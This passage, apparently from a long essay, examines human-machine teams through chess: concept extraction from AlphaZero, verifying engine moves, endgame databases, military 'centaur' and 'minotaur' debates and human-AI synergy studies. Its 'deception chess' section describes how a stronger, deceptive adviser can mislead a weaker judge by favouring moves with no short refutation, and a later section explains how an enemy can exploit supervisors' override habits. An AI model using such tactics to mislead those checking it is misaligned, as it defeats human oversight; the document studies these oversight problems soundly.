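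A late layer does not necessarily contain deeper truths about chess, however. The transformer is rated about 2750 in standard chess, but Lomasov and colleagues note that its rating drops towards amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a random order. Some of what it has learned must therefore depend on the usual starting position. Schut and colleagues extracted and tested their concepts only in standard chess, so it is unknown how far those concepts also depend on that position.

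### Putting concepts into words

The grandmasters had to guess what their puzzles had in common because the vectors came without descriptions. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, started with descriptions instead. They asked language models to propose chess motifs as short programs that return "true" or "false" for any position. They kept a motif if it was more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and did not largely duplicate another. To explain why an engine prefers one move to another, their method selects motifs that usually appear after the better move but not after the worse one, and a language model puts them into words.

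They also devised a strict test of whether an explanation generalises. For each of 100 starting positions, they checked the chosen motifs on 24 positions that the model had not seen. Eight came from good continuations and eight from the inferior move. The last eight began like the good continuations but then included a mistake that lost the advantage, so they looked very similar to positions where the motif should hold. The score was the lowest of the accuracies on these three groups. When the language models explained the moves directly, they averaged 8 per cent, often because they relied on an irrelevant detail such as the position of one pawn. With the discovered motifs, they averaged 24 per cent.

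Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the new method's in 60 per cent of 232 judgements. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9, so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. The players did not take a test afterwards, so their preferences do not show whether either kind of explanation would have taught them anything.

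The motifs are readable because they use ideas that people already have words for. Most of the language models proposed a material advantage and the bishop pair, which every club player knows. Press and Golubev also measure how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, and do not claim that it reproduces the engine's reasoning. Schut and colleagues' concepts, by contrast, come from inside the engine and may be new, but nobody can state exactly what they are. The test with near-identical bad positions could be useful for both approaches, since a concept vector that also fits positions where the plan no longer works is a poor basis for a lesson.

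### What a controlled experiment could look like

An experiment on much simpler material shows one way to add the missing control groups. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes lessons on forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. Learners solved practice puzzles with an engine's recommended moves. Some received no explanation, some a useful one, and some a "placebic" one, which has the form of a reason but no helpful content. All then solved new puzzles. Comparing the three groups separates the effect of a useful explanation from the effects of practice and of being told something.

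For AlphaZero's concepts, the control group could study equally surprising AlphaZero moves that belong to other concepts. Both groups would get the same amount of practice and learn to expect strange answers, but only one would study examples of the concept being tested. If that group then solved 47 per cent of the puzzles, as the four grandmasters did, and the control group solved 36 per cent, the difference would reach twice its standard error with about 160 answers per group. That would take 13 to 14 players in each group, solving 12 puzzles each. It would be hard to recruit enough world champions, but ordinary grandmasters could take part.

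Outside chess, an experiment with control groups has shown that people can learn a strategy from a machine and pass it on. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,155 people to collect points by moving through a network of links. The best strategy was to take early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found this strategy within minutes, but people tended to avoid the losses.

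The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the first-generation players were machines, and the other 15 contained only humans. People in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, watched and copied that player's moves, and then solved new networks on their own. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and in nine of those, people in every later generation used it. Between about 30 and 50 per cent of the people in each of these generations also described the strategy in their own words, although they knew that nobody in the next generation would read what they wrote.

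Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts among humans if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it easily, and can see that it works. Their task met all three conditions. Its strategy can be stated in one sentence, and the score shows the benefit immediately. AlphaZero's concepts may meet the first condition, but nobody has put them into a sentence, and their advantage may appear only after ten or more accurate moves.

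## Checking moves one could not have found

A chess player who gets a move from an engine rarely sees its benefit as quickly as the people in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment did. How well a weaker player can judge a stronger player's move depends on whether the weaker player is trying to predict, check or understand it.

### Predicting, checking and understanding

Predicting a move means naming it before seeing it. Checking a move means establishing that it is good after seeing it, without relying on the strength of whoever suggested it. Understanding a move means knowing why it works well enough to find similar moves in new positions. The second set of puzzles in the AlphaZero experiment was meant to test understanding in this sense.

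People can have one of these abilities without the others. A club player who overlooked a checkmate in three moves can easily confirm it once someone points it out. A Go professional who has memorised an engine's corner sequence can predict the engine's next move without knowing what would go wrong with a different one. A chess player may understand that an advanced pawn weakens the enemy king but be unable to check whether a queen sacrifice that exploits this weakness works in the current position.

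The human in a centaur mainly needs to check the moves the engine finds. A human who could reliably tell good moves from bad ones would catch the engine's errors without being able to play at its level. Telling them apart is easy for some kinds of move and close to impossible for others.

### Which moves have a short proof

Suppose an engine announces that White can force checkmate in n moves, and that White has w legal moves at each turn and Black has b. To check the claim, a person follows only the engine's move for White each time, but every reply by Black. Black replies n − 1 times before the mate, so the person has to go through

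b^(n − 1)

lines of play. Someone searching for the mate without help may have to try all of White's moves as well, which gives up to

w^n × b^(n − 1)

lines. For a mate in three with w = 30 and b = 3, checking takes 9 lines and searching takes up to 243,000.

The number of replies Black has matters as much as the length of the mate. If every white move is a check that leaves Black one legal reply, a mate in ten is a single line. If Black has three legal replies each time, there are 19,683 lines. An engine normally displays only the line with the best defence it found, so the person has to enter Black's other replies to see how White answers them.

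A quiet positional move has no such proof. If an engine rates a rook move 20 centipawns above the alternatives, its lines end in positions that themselves need evaluating, rather than in mate or the win of a piece. The person can accept the engine's evaluation of those positions, which leaves the move without an independent check, or rely on their own weaker judgement.

Bad moves are often easier to expose than good moves are to confirm, because one strong reply is enough to refute a bad move. But if a much weaker player finds no refutation, that is little evidence that the move is good. This is partly why Shin Jin-seo avoided fights against KataGo. A few quiet positions have short proofs that need no search, as when a player sees that nothing can cross the wall of a fortress.

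### Knowing who will win but not how

A person who can't check a stronger player's moves may still know how the game is likely to end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains it using Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not predict all of its moves. But they knew that it chose moves to reach winning positions, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

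According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as people become surer of a program's strength, they become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. This is partly an argument against the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

A player weaker than an engine cannot predict every one of its moves without a machine's help, but may be able to predict most of them, because many moves in a chess game are obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Someone who predicts each of the engine's moves with 95 per cent accuracy will get all 40 moves of a game right only about 13 per cent of the time, and the misses will tend to come where the engine's extra strength matters most.

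For a centaur, this is a reason to accept moves that the human can't check. It doesn't help the human identify the rare mistake, because it concerns the engine's results as a whole. This reasoning also depends on knowing what the stronger player is trying to achieve, which Deep Blue's programmers knew because they had written the program. If a similarly strong adviser wanted its client to lose, the client would find the individual moves just as hard to predict and would probably lose.

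### Queen against rook

Endgame databases provide a case in which the machine's moves are certainly right. Such a database gives the result and the best move for every position with a particular set of pieces. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories who also built the chess machine Belle, made one of the first, for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, explains the method:

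1. A program generates all 1.9 million positions and marks with 0 those in which one player is already checkmated.
2. It takes back one move from each of these and marks the resulting positions with 1, because the player to move can give mate at once.
3. It looks for positions in which every legal move leads to a position marked 1, and marks them with 2. The player to move can't avoid being mated.
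4. It keeps working backwards in this way until it finds no new positions to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

The highest mark was 61 half-moves, so the longest win takes 31 moves, counted to mate or to the capture of the rook.

Nobody could verify the table by judging 1.9 million positions, but a second program can test each entry against its neighbours. If a position has the mark 12, every legal move from it must lead to a position with an odd mark, and the highest of those marks must be 11. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wrote in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that the only known way to validate a database was to compare it with another built from scratch. Either check lets people be confident in the moves without understanding them.

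Chess players had known since the 18th century that the queen usually wins this ending, and in 1895 Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book about it. The American grandmaster Walter Browne still failed to win it against Belle, which defended using the database. Some accounts date the match to 1977, but DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, and Rubery, in *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, give 1978.

Browne started from one of the two positions that require the full 31 moves, which left him 19 to spare before the 50-move rule allowed a draw. After 45 moves he saw that he wouldn't win in time and conceded the draw. He studied the ending and tried again later that month from a different position, capturing the rook on the 50th move. In the last 16 moves he repeatedly used zugzwang, in which a player who would be safe if they could pass has to make a move that damages their position.

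Browne had learned enough to win, but his play was still far from perfect, since no position in the ending requires more than 31 moves. The ending is difficult partly because some of the best moves look wrong. The defender may have to move the rook far from the king, although this seems to let the queen attack both pieces at once. In one important defence, the rook guards the third row from the edge. To break it, the queen retreats from a square where it appears to dominate the board. John Nunn, a grandmaster who has written three books based on endgame databases, thinks a strong player can probably work out during a game how to break a defence one row closer to the edge, but must already know how to break this one.

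The world champions Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov also failed when Friedel persuaded them to try the ending together against his home computer after a tournament round. Peter Leko, then a 14-year-old talent staying at Friedel's house, failed at first too. The next morning he said he had found the winning strategy while lying in bed in the dark, and he then beat the computer without a mistake. This is only an anecdote, but it describes understanding in the sense used above, because Leko could apply the strategy without the machine's help. The strategy must also be compact enough for a person to remember.

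Nunn breaks the win into four phases. In the first, the attacker brings up the king and tries to drive the enemy king to an edge. Each of the other three defeats a particular defence. He sometimes recommends a slower method than the database does, because it is more systematic and easier for people to follow. Grandmasters still go wrong. In a 2006 game between Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko, the player with the queen had a win at move 111 but moved their king to the wrong square, allowing a draw by stalemate.

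### Two bishops against a knight

Adding one piece made the lessons much harder. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and knight were supposed to draw against a king and two bishops. Players accepted this for more than 130 years, although their book gave no analysis of it. In the early 1980s Thompson asked John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, which five-piece ending to examine next, and Roycroft suggested this one. The database showed that the bishops win from nearly every position, including the supposed draw. EG, the endgame magazine that Roycroft edited, published the result in 1983.

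Roycroft then tried to learn the ending himself. He was a strong player below master level, but he had previously played every move perfectly in a test on king and rook against king and knight. In October 1984 he began studying the two-bishop ending with any aid except the database, from which he had only 12 sample lines. The researchers tested him after this and planned to test him again once he had used the database without restriction. For any position, the database gave all the best moves and the number of moves left until the win, but no reasons.

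Michie and Hayes-Michie report that Roycroft achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the whole ending. His description of one sample win gives some idea of which parts he had learned. He divided it into five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Approximate length in moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped king or bishop | Up to 12 |
| 2 | Black retreats to the Kling and Horwitz position | 14 |
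| 3 | White drives the black king out of it for good | 8 |
| 4 | Black struggles to set up the position again elsewhere | More than 20 |
| 5 | White wins the knight | 12 |

For the third phase, Roycroft knew of exactly four positions that White could aim for. The fourth phase, the longest, had no comparable target. He described it as fluid and difficult, with moments of "excruciating slowness and mystery", and noted that no textbook covered it. A person can learn to steer towards a known position, but in this phase the database gave Roycroft only the next move and a falling count of the moves left.

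The longest win takes 66 moves to capture the knight, more than the usual limit of 50. In 1988 the international chess federation raised the limit to 75 for this ending and several others, but restored 50 for all of them in 1992. Some positions that the database counts as wins are therefore draws in tournament play.

### Thirteen experts and a 71-move win

Michie and Hayes-Michie next studied queen against two bishops, which they thought even harder to understand. Roycroft sent a 71-move win from the database to 13 masters, analysts and endgame specialists and asked them to describe its main features in their own words. Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity.

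The first found no distinct phases but noticed that the queen often moves far away to control important squares. This person ended by asking how White would win if Black chose a different defence at move 33 or 34. That question shows why a long line of play is not a proof. Even with only two replies for Black each time, a 71-move win contains 2^70 lines, or about a billion trillion. The database can cover them only because many lines lead to the same positions.

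The second expert wrote a detailed account in four phases and named several manoeuvres, all already familiar to strong players, such as gradually taking away the safe squares around the black king and bishops. But the expert saw no pattern in the order of the manoeuvres and suspected there might be none. If the computer had used an unknown manoeuvre, the expert added, it might have escaped notice because it was unknown. The phases might also be something people invent to make the moves teachable. The expert thought the most important thing players had learned from the database was that the ending is generally a win, except for one known type of drawn position.

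The third compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen and divided the win into stages of 10, 33 and 28 moves. This makes the whole plan clear, but a player can't work out from it which move to make.

Three replies out of 13 are a poor sample, and people who found the moves baffling may have been the least likely to answer. No one tested the three respondents by having them play the ending. Their replies still show how experts can follow a perfect demonstration and recognise many of its parts without learning to produce it.

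The same project also tried to make a program produce explicit concepts. Its Cigol system received examples of illegal positions and proposed general rules for a person to accept, reject or name. After two examples in which the kings stood illegally next to each other, the program proposed a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. The program then introduced a new relation that held between rows 4 and 5 and between rows 5 and 6, and the user named it "adjacent". A person can check such a concept quickly, but this was a tiny problem with three pieces. Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped to extend the method to endings that experts couldn't master, but they report no comparable description of the two-bishop wins.

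### What larger databases taught

Databases have since grown far too large for a person to study position by position. The complete set for seven pieces, finished in 2018, covers about 424 trillion positions, and its longest forced mate takes 549 moves. Work on the eight-piece set was still under way in 2026. A partial table released in 2025 contains only 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games.

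The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins that Lewis Stiller found in 1991, and thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than a beginner did. Players have had much less trouble learning the results. For example, they used to think that a queen and bishop could not beat two rooks, but the databases proved that the queen and bishop usually win, which ruined nearly all the composed puzzles based on that ending.

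The rules of correspondence chess let a player claim a win without showing how to achieve it. Since 2014, players have been able to claim a win or draw based on a six-piece endgame database, and since 2020 based on a seven-piece one. The 50-move limit doesn't apply to these claims.

A table of perfect results is also limited as a teaching tool. Thompson told Friedel that when a position was drawn, his program made no effort to win and sometimes gave up its extra material, because it treated all drawing moves as equally good. A human teacher would prefer the move that sets the opponent the hardest problems, but the table doesn't show which move that is.

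### Advisers who may be lying

An adviser, unlike a database, can try to mislead the player. In 2023 members of the online forum LessWrong began organising games of "deception chess" to see how easily an adviser with better understanding could fool a weaker player. The weaker player faces a computer and chooses each move with advice from three people. One of them tries to help and the other two try to make the player lose, but the player doesn't know which is which.

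In the first game described in *Deception Chess*, a player called Alex A faced Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com. Somebody outside the game assigned the advisers' roles at random and told the advisers in private. In the second game, Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, faced Komodo 10, which Chess.com rates at only 1400. Thibodeaux also had one honest adviser and two deceptive ones.

With this line-up, following the majority is dangerous, because the two deceivers can agree on a bad move. The player has to check the moves or work out who is honest. Suppose an honest adviser's suggestions visibly backfire 10 per cent of the time and a deceptive adviser's 30 per cent. Before the game, each adviser has a one-in-three chance of being the honest one. If an adviser's suggestion backfires, the chance that this adviser is honest falls to 14 per cent, and a second failure lowers it to 5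 per cent. But the player may already have lost the game after two failures, and a deceiver can also give good advice until a single lie would decide the game.

Deceivers do best with moves that have no short refutation. An honest adviser can expose a move that loses a piece by showing the opponent's reply, but an argument over a poor positional move may come down to one adviser's word against another's. However, a deceptive adviser in the first game noticed that a deceiver who recommends such a move can't plausibly give in when the others object. An honest adviser would know that both of the others were lying and would have no reason to be persuaded. Another participant suggested offering a second move as an acceptable compromise.

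Ordinary confusion about chess notation also kept the player from properly comparing suggestions, and people had to explain the notation during the second game. One observer pointed out that the honest adviser might have hesitated to stop and teach it, for fear of seeming to manipulate the player.

Two games with different players and opponents provide almost no evidence of how often deception works. If a player scored 60 per cent with a single honest adviser and 40 per cent with this mixture of advisers, the organisers would need about 48 decisive games of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. They would also need games without advice to find out whether a player who suspects everyone would do better alone.

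Testing single decisions would be faster than playing whole games. One commenter proposed using positions in which strong players agree on the best move but weak players can't see it. *AI debate*, a follow-up exercise on the same forum, asks readers rated below 1900 on Lichess to judge a written debate between two fictional chess AIs. They may not use an engine and should try not to move the pieces. Readers must judge the advice without seeing how it turns out, so the exercise tests their ability to check it more directly than a whole game does.

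### Whether explanations help people check

The deception games leave open whether better explanations would protect a weaker player. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that recent chess research concentrates on evaluating positions and choosing moves more than on explanation, players' awareness of their own uncertainty, or collaboration between humans and AI. They also distinguish correct or useful explanations from faithful ones, which reflect how the program actually chose the move. A language model can write a fluent explanation that is wrong or unrelated to its choice.

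A player deciding whether to play a single move needs an explanation that is correct more than one that is faithful to how the engine chose the move. If the explanation includes a line that wins a rook by force, the player can check that line without knowing how the engine found it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know where the engine will go wrong in future, because a made-up reason doesn't help predict its other decisions.

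An experiment on advice should therefore include bad moves as well as good ones. Suppose players who see only the recommended move accept 60 per cent of good recommendations and 40 per cent of bad ones, and players who also see an explanation accept 80 per cent and 60 per cent. The explanations make the advice more persuasive, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so players are no better at telling good moves from bad. Press and Golubev could not have detected this when they compared explanations, because they recorded only players' preferences.

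Mathematicians can check an AI system's work in a way that chess players mostly cannot. By 2026, AI systems were writing proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a checking program tests every step against fixed logical rules. People still have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't need to follow the argument or trust the system that wrote it. In chess, short forced wins and database positions can be checked in a comparable way, but a recommendation to move a rook to another file cannot, because it rests on an estimate rather than an exact claim that a checker could test. Even with a certified proof, mathematicians may know that a theorem is true and still have to work out why, just as Roycroft knew that the bishops won long before he could reliably win with them.

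## Whether the lessons carry over to other human-machine teams

Writers on war, science, education and work have all used the chess centaur as an argument for human-machine teams. The argument depends on two claims, that centaurs beat engines in chess and that the other activity resembles chess in the ways that matter. The first claim is well supported for the tournaments of 2005 to 2008 but has very little support for today's engines.

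### Freestyle chess at the Pentagon

In 2015 Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, was promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to strengthen conventional deterrence with new combinations of technology, organisation and ways of fighting. Defense News' *Human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015) reported that Work answered fears that this meant "killer robots" with the example of freestyle chess. In a speech that November, according to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015), he said that Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov had mattered less than the 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three PCs beat "a field of supercomputers and grandmasters".

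Claims about human-machine teams soon went beyond the tournament's results. According to Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015), Jason Matheny, who directed the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, said that a mediocre player with a mediocre program can beat any grandmaster and any top program. In *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, Work cites a book by Tyler Cowen for the claim that a person with a machine always beats a machine.

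The record doesn't support the words "any" or "always". ZackS won one event and later ranked 33rd among regular freestyle players, and engines on their own led three of the first six preliminaries. Work also relied on a result that was already ten years old. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, the centaurs' lead over engines was small enough to be due to chance, and Cowen himself later wrote that programs had taken over the human's main task.

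Work's second reason for keeping people involved, which did not depend on chess, was that automated systems use algorithms based on old data, while a thinking adversary keeps changing strategy. He made exceptions for cyberattacks, electronic warfare and missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound, because they leave no time for a person to step in.

Paul Scharre, a military analyst who had worked with him, developed the idea under the name "centaur warfighting". As Sparrow and Henschke (2023) summarise his case in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, machines are better at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people are better at handling unexpected situations and making moral judgements, so a team will outperform either alone in most operations. One of his examples is C-RAM, a radar-controlled gun that destroys incoming rockets and shells. It could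 choose and hit targets by itself, but a person has to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

### When the machine directs the human

Sparrow and Henschke expect machines to direct people instead. They call such a team a "minotaur", which has a bull's head on a human body, whereas a centaur has a human head on a horse's body. Their main reason is that AI has advanced faster at planning than robots have at handling objects. In Amazon's warehouses, programs tell workers what to fetch and where to find it. In land and naval warfare, Sparrow and Henschke expect people to carry, load and repair weapons while programs choose the targets.

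Sparrow and Henschke also argue that many apparent centaurs are already minotaurs because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much once it has proved generally reliable. If the person hardly ever contradicts the machine, the machine is effectively in charge. They suspect this is true of C-RAM. Something similar but harmless happened in the last two PAL/CSS tournaments, where anyone who entered an engine's moves by hand counted as a centaur.

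Sparrow and Henschke argue that once AI performs well enough, soldiers who insist on their own judgement over the machine's will endanger themselves and the people around them. This is Ciancarini and Pareschi's asymmetric error channel applied to combat, and again the argument is made without measurements. Sparrow and Henschke also acknowledge that the label "minotaur" depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A squad led by a program is a minotaur, but it may belong to a larger force that human officers command.

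Defence writers have not settled on either picture. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, online by 2025, still uses Scharre's chess analogy to argue that cooperation produces a better game than either partner could play alone. The institute's *Neocentaur* distinguishes centaurs from minotaurs and says commanders should fit each AI system to its purpose and train its users, as they would with any weapon. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) objects to treating AI as a mere tool.

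Others doubt that humans will keep a meaningful role. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop intuition through practice and lose it when they defer to machines. It adds that if everyone relies on the same models, nobody will think differently enough to notice what the models miss. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Machines are also moving into planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base that was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses.

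### What experiments outside games have found

None of these writers compares a military team with its machine working alone, but researchers in other fields have often compared human-machine teams with the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision, as in a centaur.

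The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. For synergy, this is roughly

g = (team's average − better partner's average) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and a small correction adjusts for sample size. A g of −0.23 means that the team scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below its better member.

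| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the human | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

On average, the teams outperformed the human alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better partner working alone. The exception was teams in which the human was the stronger partner, and such teams no longer exist in chess or Go.

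One of the experiments suggests why relative strength matters. Participants classified hotel reviews as real or fake and identified birds in photographs, with advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both tasks. People alone classified 55 per cent of the reviews correctly, and the teams 69 per cent. People alone identified 81 per cent of the birds correctly, and the teams 90 per cent.

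When people departed from the AI's advice on reviews, they introduced four more errors per 100 cases than they fixed. On birds, they fixed 17 more than they introduced. The AI was wrong in 27 of every 100 cases in both tasks, so a shortage of errors to correct can't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. A human working with Stockfish is worse off than either group, because the engine makes few errors and the human would struggle to recognise them.

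*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate the leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI. They had AI agents find and code the studies, and checked only small samples by hand. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat humans alone by 0.53. Only 171 results included the AI working alone, and in those, teams did 0.35 worse than their better member. The uncertainty ranges of the two synergy estimates overlap, so the newer figure is not evidence that teams have got worse.

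Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to establish a benefit. Dividing the work this way resembles a centaur player choosing the opening and leaving the tactics to the engine, rather than reviewing every move.

Most participants also had little chance to learn when to trust their partner. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment gave participants one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. ZackS, by contrast, had long experience with engines when they won their tournament.

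In studies that gave people explanations of the AI's advice but no feedback on results, synergy was −0.31. In studies that gave people both, it was +0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so another difference between the studies may explain the result. Practice probably helps people judge an AI partner, but if the partner rarely makes errors, people will have few to correct, however much feedback they get.

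Some recent results do show synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly on their own, and people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve, so they were not just copying its answers. But much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

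A medical study reached a similar result without overrides. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that researchers pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems, and that mixed groups were more accurate than either kind alone because the two made different errors. Such pooling works best when the members are similarly accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a machine and several people are each right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds that the machine is right are 4 to 1. One person who disagrees makes the odds even, and a second turns them against the machine. If the machine is instead right 99.9 per cent of the time, the odds start at 999 to 1 and each dissenter still divides them by 4. It would then take five dissenters to turn the odds against the machine, since 4⁵ is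 1,024.

### Scientists, writers and workers

Ross King, who helped build some of the first robot scientists, draws a lesson from chess that is almost the opposite of Work's. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that people who could improve on the early chess programs may add nothing to stronger ones, or even make their play worse, and he expects a similar change in science. He wants the amount of human oversight to depend on how well a system has performed, how uncertain the case is, and whether a mistake could be reversed. He thinks scientists should not overrule a well-tested machine merely because its conclusion conflicts with their intuition, and should settle the disagreement by experiment if nobody knows whether they or the machine are more reliable.

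This fits the chess evidence better than the claim that teams always win. It also depends on King's point that, in science, nature may be hard to understand but isn't trying to deceive anyone. An experiment can therefore settle a disagreement between human and machine, although it may take years.

King also proposes a test of whether people can learn from machines, taken from Donald Michie, one of the researchers who studied how Roycroft learned the two-bishop ending. A machine passes if it can communicate what it has learned so that people perform better than they could by studying the data alone. In a 2018 experiment that King describes, participants could not reliably work out a relationship from examples, but they could apply a definition written by a learning program to new cases. The lessons on AlphaZero's concepts had no control group, so they could not show whether AlphaZero passes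 this test.

In *Why I Don't Believe In Centaurs*, the British writer Ian Leslie (2026) rejects a common defence of writing with AI, that the ideas are human and the machine only helps to express them, because he considers writing and thinking too closely intertwined. He believes that people who let AI do much of the drafting deceive themselves if they feel they did the thinking. If he is right, the division of labour that looks promising in experiments is hard to achieve in writing, and nobody can list a writer's overrides as they can a chess player's. However, his objection concerns authorship more than quality. An essay could be better than its author would have written alone and still not be fully the author's work.

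The economic version of the argument assumes that some human task will remain. Coey (2026) dates the centaur age of chess from 2005 to about 2014 and thinks more occupations are now entering their own centaur ages. In his model, output is Y = min(A, B), where AI can do tasks of type A but not type B. People who do B prosper because B limits output, however much A the machines produce. Choosing a chess move turned out to involve no B, but we can't tell from the history of chess whether a particular job does.

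### How war differs from a board game

Each difference between war and a game changes at least one term in the break-even rule for overrides, pG > qL, so the rule can be used to sort the differences. Here p is the chance that an override helps, q is the chance that it harms, and G and L are the average gain and loss.

A chess engine has the exact rules and can train on the real game. According to Sparrow and Henschke, machines would already direct military operations better than people if war consisted only of moving units on a screen. The difficulty is representing weapons, units and terrain accurately in a simulation. A program trained on an inaccurate simulation will make more mistakes, which strengthens the case for overrides.

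But unfamiliar situations confuse people too. If the machine made 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, the skilled partner in the earlier arithmetic would be right in two out of three overrides. If that person now caught only half the errors and rejected 20 per cent of the good decisions, 50 overrides would be right and 180 wrong. That is a success rate of only 22 per cent, even though the machine makes far more mistakes than a chess engine.

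Hidden information can also favour either partner. Both members of a chess team see the whole board, so the human has no extra facts to contribute. An officer may know that a friendly unit has moved when the program has no record of it, and can then be right to overrule the program however well it analyses its data. Yet the program may combine more sensor reports than any soldier can see, which Sparrow and Henschke give as a reason to follow it. Hidden information doesn't by itself put a task beyond machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) follows its account of AlphaGo with a case from professional poker, where players bluff and conceal their cards.

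The case for human authority is clearer when goals change. If a government decides halfway through an operation that it wants a ceasefire, a program pursuing the old objective will choose the wrong actions however well it calculates. It would be better to give the program the new objective than to catch each unsuitable action. Annett and Giordano (2026) similarly argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time a program requests approval for a strike, it may already have made the most important decisions.

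Slow and unreliable feedback weakens the case for applying these lessons to other teams. Chess players soon learn the result of a game and can have a stronger engine score every move. A military commander may never find out what would have happened after a different order, and so has little chance to learn which overrides help. This also makes it hard for researchers to measure the commander's contribution. Some operators also have far less time to check an idea. The operator of an air-defence gun has seconds, while correspondence chess players can take days.

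Another difference favours the human. A chess player who rejects the engine's move must choose another, but a person who refuses to authorise a strike can often wait and look again. L is then small compared with G, because a genuine target may still be attacked later, while a strike on the wrong building can't be undone. The opposite is true against an incoming rocket, because people may die if nobody acts.

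Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls the best-known military override. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report an apparent American missile launch because he believed, correctly, that the computerised warning was false. If such a system gave a false alarm every five years and a real attack came once in 500 years, an officer who disbelieved every alarm would be right 100 times out of 101. But disbelieving every alarm would be better than acting on every alarm only if missing a real attack were less than 100 times as bad as acting on a false alarm.

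Petrov's decision is therefore a good example of selective overriding, but it is little support for letting people overrule machines in general. It is also famous because it turned out well, just as correspondence champions choose to describe games that turned out well.

### An opponent who knows when the human steps in

Deception makes a machine's weaknesses matter more, because an enemy can search for them, as the adversary that beat KataGo did. An enemy can also study the people who supervise the machine. If they rarely contradict it, the enemy only has to fool the machine. If they always step in at a certain warning sign, the enemy can produce that sign on purpose.

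Suppose the sign appears 100 times, the supervisor overrides the machine each time, and 80 of the overrides are right. If right and wrong overrides matter equally, the habit is well worth keeping. But if an enemy learns of the habit and fakes the sign another 300 times, only 80 of the 400 overrides are right. The habit then does serious harm, although neither the supervisor nor the machine has become any worse.

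A simple game shows what the supervisor could do instead. The enemy either attacks the machine's weakness or only pretends to. Trusting the machine during a real attack costs the team a, overriding it during a pretence costs b, and the other two combinations cost nothing. If the supervisor overrides with probability x, the expected costs are

real attack: (1 − x)a

pretence: xb

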